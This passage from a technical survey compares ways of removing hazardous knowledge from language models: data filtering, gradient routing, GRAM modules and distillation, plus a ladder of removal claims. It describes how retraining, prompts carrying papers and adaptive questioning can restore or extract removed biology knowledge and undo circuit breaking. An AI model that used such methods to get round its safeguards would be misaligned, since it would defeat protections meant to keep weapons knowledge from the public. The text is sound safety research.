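Unlearning starts from a network that already has the knowledge. Developers who decide before training what a model shouldn't know can instead filter the training data, or make the network store the unwanted knowledge in parts they later delete. Developers who didn't plan ahead can train a new network on the old one's outputs alone. In most experiments, the unwanted knowledge is much harder to retrain into these networks than into ones that went through ordinary unlearning, but these methods cost more and have limitations of their own.

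### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. Each model saw 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect, and about 8% of documents did.
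2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the suspect documents and let the harmless ones back in.

In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and dropped every suspect document. They used the classifier in only one version of the final phase, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

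The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored about as well as guessing when they had to rank the full text of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a dangerous topic comes up.

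Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text these models had already been trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can easily run thousands more. They expect attackers to be limited by data instead, since WMDP was already expensive to build and truly hazardous text would be harder to collect. The knowledge being withheld was also modest, since even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the four-option questions correctly.

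Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

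Filtering also seems to work poorly on tendencies such as toxicity. Other teams trained models on data without toxic text, and these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge.

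### Confining knowledge to parts that developers can delete

A filter needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict filter would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous documents.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced *gradient routing*, which is less sensitive to missed documents. The developer reserves some weights before training. Hazardous text passes through the whole network, but a mask blocks the resulting updates everywhere except in the reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training.

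A small example shows why this works even when some labels are missing. Suppose a network predicts hazardous text with the sum c + v, where c comes from the general weights and v from the reserved ones. Both start at 0, and the target is 1. Ordinary training moves them equally, so both end at 0.5, and deleting v leaves half of the knowledge. If hazardous text can update only v, v ends at 1 and c stays at 0, so deleting v removes all the knowledge.

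Now suppose that half of the hazardous texts have no label, so they update both v and c. Then v moves at every step and c at every second step, and they end at 2/3 and 1/3. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once the reserved part predicts hazardous text well, little error is left for the general weights to learn from. Filtering would instead drop the labelled half, and enough normal training on the rest would bring c to 1.

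Cloud and colleagues' first results with routing were mixed. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests. When some forest stories lacked labels, routing removed more than filtering, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it also made the model worse at other stories. Filtering was the most robust method when all the labels were present. After correcting for the general damage routing caused, they found that it did no better than RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random point.

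In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the prediction loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). After repair training on general text and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The effect also held for words they hadn't routed. But it is hard to say how complete the removal was without a model that never saw virology for comparison.

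Shilov and colleagues' version, *selective gradient masking*, prepares the network for the deletion while it trains. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Active during prediction | Weights it can update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All but the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

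The harmless text teaches the general weights to manage without the reserved ones. In a test on English Wikipedia, the knowledge to remove was biology, and the reserved part consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer of a model with 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues removed the part and then retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology. They counted how much biology it had to read before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

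| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model therefore relearned biology as slowly as one that had never read any of the four subjects, while it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. However, its general performance only matched that of a model trained with about 5% less computing power, and a slightly worse model may relearn more slowly for reasons unrelated to biology. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that started from an equally weak point, its advantage over the looser filter disappeared late in retraining. That advantage is therefore less certain than the large gap between masking and RMU.

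They also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the general weights. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, the general weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as ordinary training would from about 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

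### GRAM and its costs

The most developed version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Each MLP layer gets one small extra module per sensitive subject, and the layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. Setting mᵢ to 0 takes subject i out of the model. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models, for which filtering would need 16 runs. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

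Roland and colleagues score a model by its *compute ratio*. A model with a ratio of 0.8 on a subject predicts text about that subject as well as a model trained on everything did after 80% of its training. They tested GRAM on children's stories with labelled topics, comparing it with separate models trained on filtered data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. "After retraining" means after 75 more training steps on a small sample of the removed topics.

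| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, so the ratio is 0.78 even after perfect filtering. The filtered models are therefore the useful baseline. GRAM matches them closely, while MaxEnt's removal almost vanishes.

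The pattern was similar in a model with 800 million parameters and four realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training small add-on weights for each subject on top of a filtered model worked about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects at once, and when half of the training text had no label. With half the text unlabeled, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-on weights.

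Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while a module learns. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, however, they were frozen for only about half of the sensitive text, because freezing them also makes the rest of the model worse. On the children's stories, always freezing them gave a ratio of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on other stories, compared with 0.89 and 0.97 when they were never frozen. GRAM's developers can thus choose how much sensitive knowledge reaches the general weights by changing how often they freeze them.

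The retraining test was also gentle, using about half a million tokens for the realistic subjects, 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Across seven models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subject fell further behind that of the fully trained model as size increased. But an attacker would care about absolute performance, and Roland and colleagues caution that this gap is relative and that the larger models were still better at the removed subject.

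Gradually raising the weight of a GRAM module from 0 to 1 restores the subject up to the level of a fully trained model and leaves general performance unchanged. One setting therefore both adds and removes the subject, as in the LEACE family of edits, but here it controls stored knowledge, because training put that knowledge in the module. Cloud and colleagues had done something similar for steering. They routed the updates for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, and adding a number to that coordinate afterwards made the model write about California.

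### Training a new network on the outputs

All of this has to be planned before training. For a model that already exists, Lee, Foote and colleagues tested *distillation* in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). In distillation, a new network learns to copy an old one's output probabilities.

Researchers first tested whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has actually lost it. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second on only English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it rapidly. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

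So two models can give the same answers to every input and still differ in what their weights contain, and no test of outputs could detect the difference.

The small model of hiding from the audits shows why the random start matters. In that model, the right answer's lead was m·k, where k was the stored answer, and unlearning set m to 0 but left k at 1. With m at 0, the outputs are the same whatever k is, so a new network that learns only from those outputs gets no information about k and can't rebuild it. The old network kept k at 1 because k no longer affected the outputs it was being trained to match.

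Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, which is all a developer would have in practice. Training a fresh network to copy these models made the removed knowledge much harder to restore by retraining, in some cases almost as hard as in a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the teacher hides the knowledge. In a test that removed multiplication and division, the RMU teacher scored 6.8% on the removed problems and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student was less robust than the others. The right answers that Shone and Dunlap found by ranking full answer texts would probably survive this process, since a student that copies all the teacher's probabilities would copy that ranking too.

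Training a new network is nearly as expensive as starting over. A cheaper variant damages the old weights only partly before the copying begins:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network starts from scratch. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

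The evidence on WMDP is weaker. Lee and colleagues used an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25. The removed knowledge became harder to restore, but scores on MMLU fell by almost 5% and other methods had comparable trade-offs. They attribute this to insufficient training, since they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its developers had used.

### A ladder of removal claims

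"The model no longer knows this" can refer to very different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists these claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Access it covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model doesn't answer the questions in a test set | A score near chance | Queries like those in the test | A rephrased question, or a series of questions, that gets the answer |
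| 2. A given probe no longer finds the concept | That probe's score | Activations, read in one fixed way | A new probe at the same layer |
| 3. No newly trained linear probe finds it | Equal class means, and new probes tested on new data | Activations at the tested layers | A linear probe on other inputs, within a subgroup or at another layer |
| 4. No nonlinear reader finds it | Failure of several kinds of nonlinear probe | Activations, for the kinds of reader tried | One reader of another kind |
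| 5. The model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it | Many retraining runs, beside a model trained without the knowledge | Weights, up to the size of the runs | One way of retraining that is faster |
| 6. The knowledge was never in the training data | Records of the filter and a search of the data | Weights, without a limit on the attacker's method | A document that the filter missed |

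The third claim is the only one of the first five with a theorem behind it, and the theorem covers only the data used to fit the eraser. An auditor can refute the others with a single success but can't prove them, so their strength depends on how hard someone has tried. (Fel and colleagues' levels of monitoring divide up the middle of the ladder in more detail.)

A model can also satisfy a higher claim and fail a lower one. LEACE satisfies the third claim at the layer it edits, yet the behaviour may continue, because claims about activations and claims about answers concern different things. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows the reverse, satisfying the first claim as fully as any model could but failing the fifth.

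The top two claims can also change places. GRAM does not support the sixth claim, since its model trains on all the hazardous text, but when half the labels were missing, that model ended up with less hazardous knowledge than the filtered model. Filtering the data supports the sixth claim only as far as the filter is accurate.

Even a perfect filter limits only the data a model learns from, not what it can output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Spiderman. A developer can retrain a model without any copyrighted picture of the character, and the model may still draw something that resembles him, because such models are designed to generalise beyond their training data. Retraining removes particular documents but can't target a pattern that the model pieces together from many others.

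The same problem is more serious for dangerous knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless knowledge that it keeps. For example, after one route for making a toxic chemical is removed, the model may suggest another. Removing more knowledge can't fix this, because the model needs ordinary chemistry to be useful to chemists. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the task is to remove particular records, and that it can't control abilities by itself.

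The fifth claim therefore also requires that the model can't work the answer out, which is a seventh claim, not on the ladder. Only tests of the dangerous task itself can address this, and none of the filtering and routing experiments ran them, measuring prediction loss or multiple-choice accuracy instead.

### Where existing claims stand

The later audits weaken the WMDP team's argument that a low test score means the knowledge is missing. Sondej and Yang's CIR survives retraining better, but they had no model without the knowledge to compare it with. Most work on WMDP lacks this baseline, so it can't establish the fifth claim, however good the method is. O'Brien and colleagues released their models from *Deep Ignorance*, which provide such baselines for biology.

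The best evidence for the fifth claim comes from selective gradient masking, tested in a small model on knowledge that isn't dangerous. GRAM provides evidence in larger models, but against a weaker attacker. The evidence from distillation covers Korean and arithmetic.

Commercial developers seem to rely much less on removal. Anthropic writes that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, and that these defences leave the knowledge in the model. It has studied filtering weapons-related text out of training data, but has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. O'Brien and colleagues quote risk statements from 2025 that are consistent with this. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to obtain or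 make weapons, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Such precautions restrict what users can get out of a model that may contain the knowledge.

Filtering is closer to routine use than any other form of removal. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers whose 2025 reports describe it. To judge such a report by the ladder, an outsider would need to know how much hazardous text the filter missed and how quickly the model learns the subject from new data.

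The higher claims matter most for models that anyone can download. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as one of several promising ways to make such models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before release. But nobody has yet shown whether GRAM's separation survives further training to follow instructions, which every chat model needs. Roland and colleagues say this step could strengthen or weaken the separation.

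### The case for suppression

If users can only send text to a model, the risk depends on how much work it takes to get a dangerous answer out, since the contents of the weights don't harm anyone directly. These users can't retrain the model or edit its activations, so attacks that do are weak evidence about the actual risk. A company can also combine a suppressed model with output filters, monitoring, and bans for users who keep probing. Bogen and colleagues are sceptical of unlearning in general but still expect it to have limited benefits of this kind.

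Suppression can also stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, which removal can't do. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with paper abstracts, models that lacked the knowledge used it when it appeared in a prompt, while circuit breaking kept them from answering. As more models search the web on their own, suppression may protect more than removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that, for a hosted model, the two defences cover different attacks and work better together.

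The weak point in this argument is that present suppression often fails even when an attacker can only query the model. Under adaptive questioning, the unlearned models in the Microsoft study leaked almost as often as the original, so they did not meet the first claim on the ladder. Other kinds of suppression, such as Wu and colleagues' RePS vectors, do better, although they were tested on harmless concepts.

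The argument also assumes that the weights stay private and unchanged. But thieves could copy them, and many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. That is enough to break circuit breaking by accident, as training on Wikipedia text did. A company that relies on suppression would have to repeat its tests after every such change. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models.
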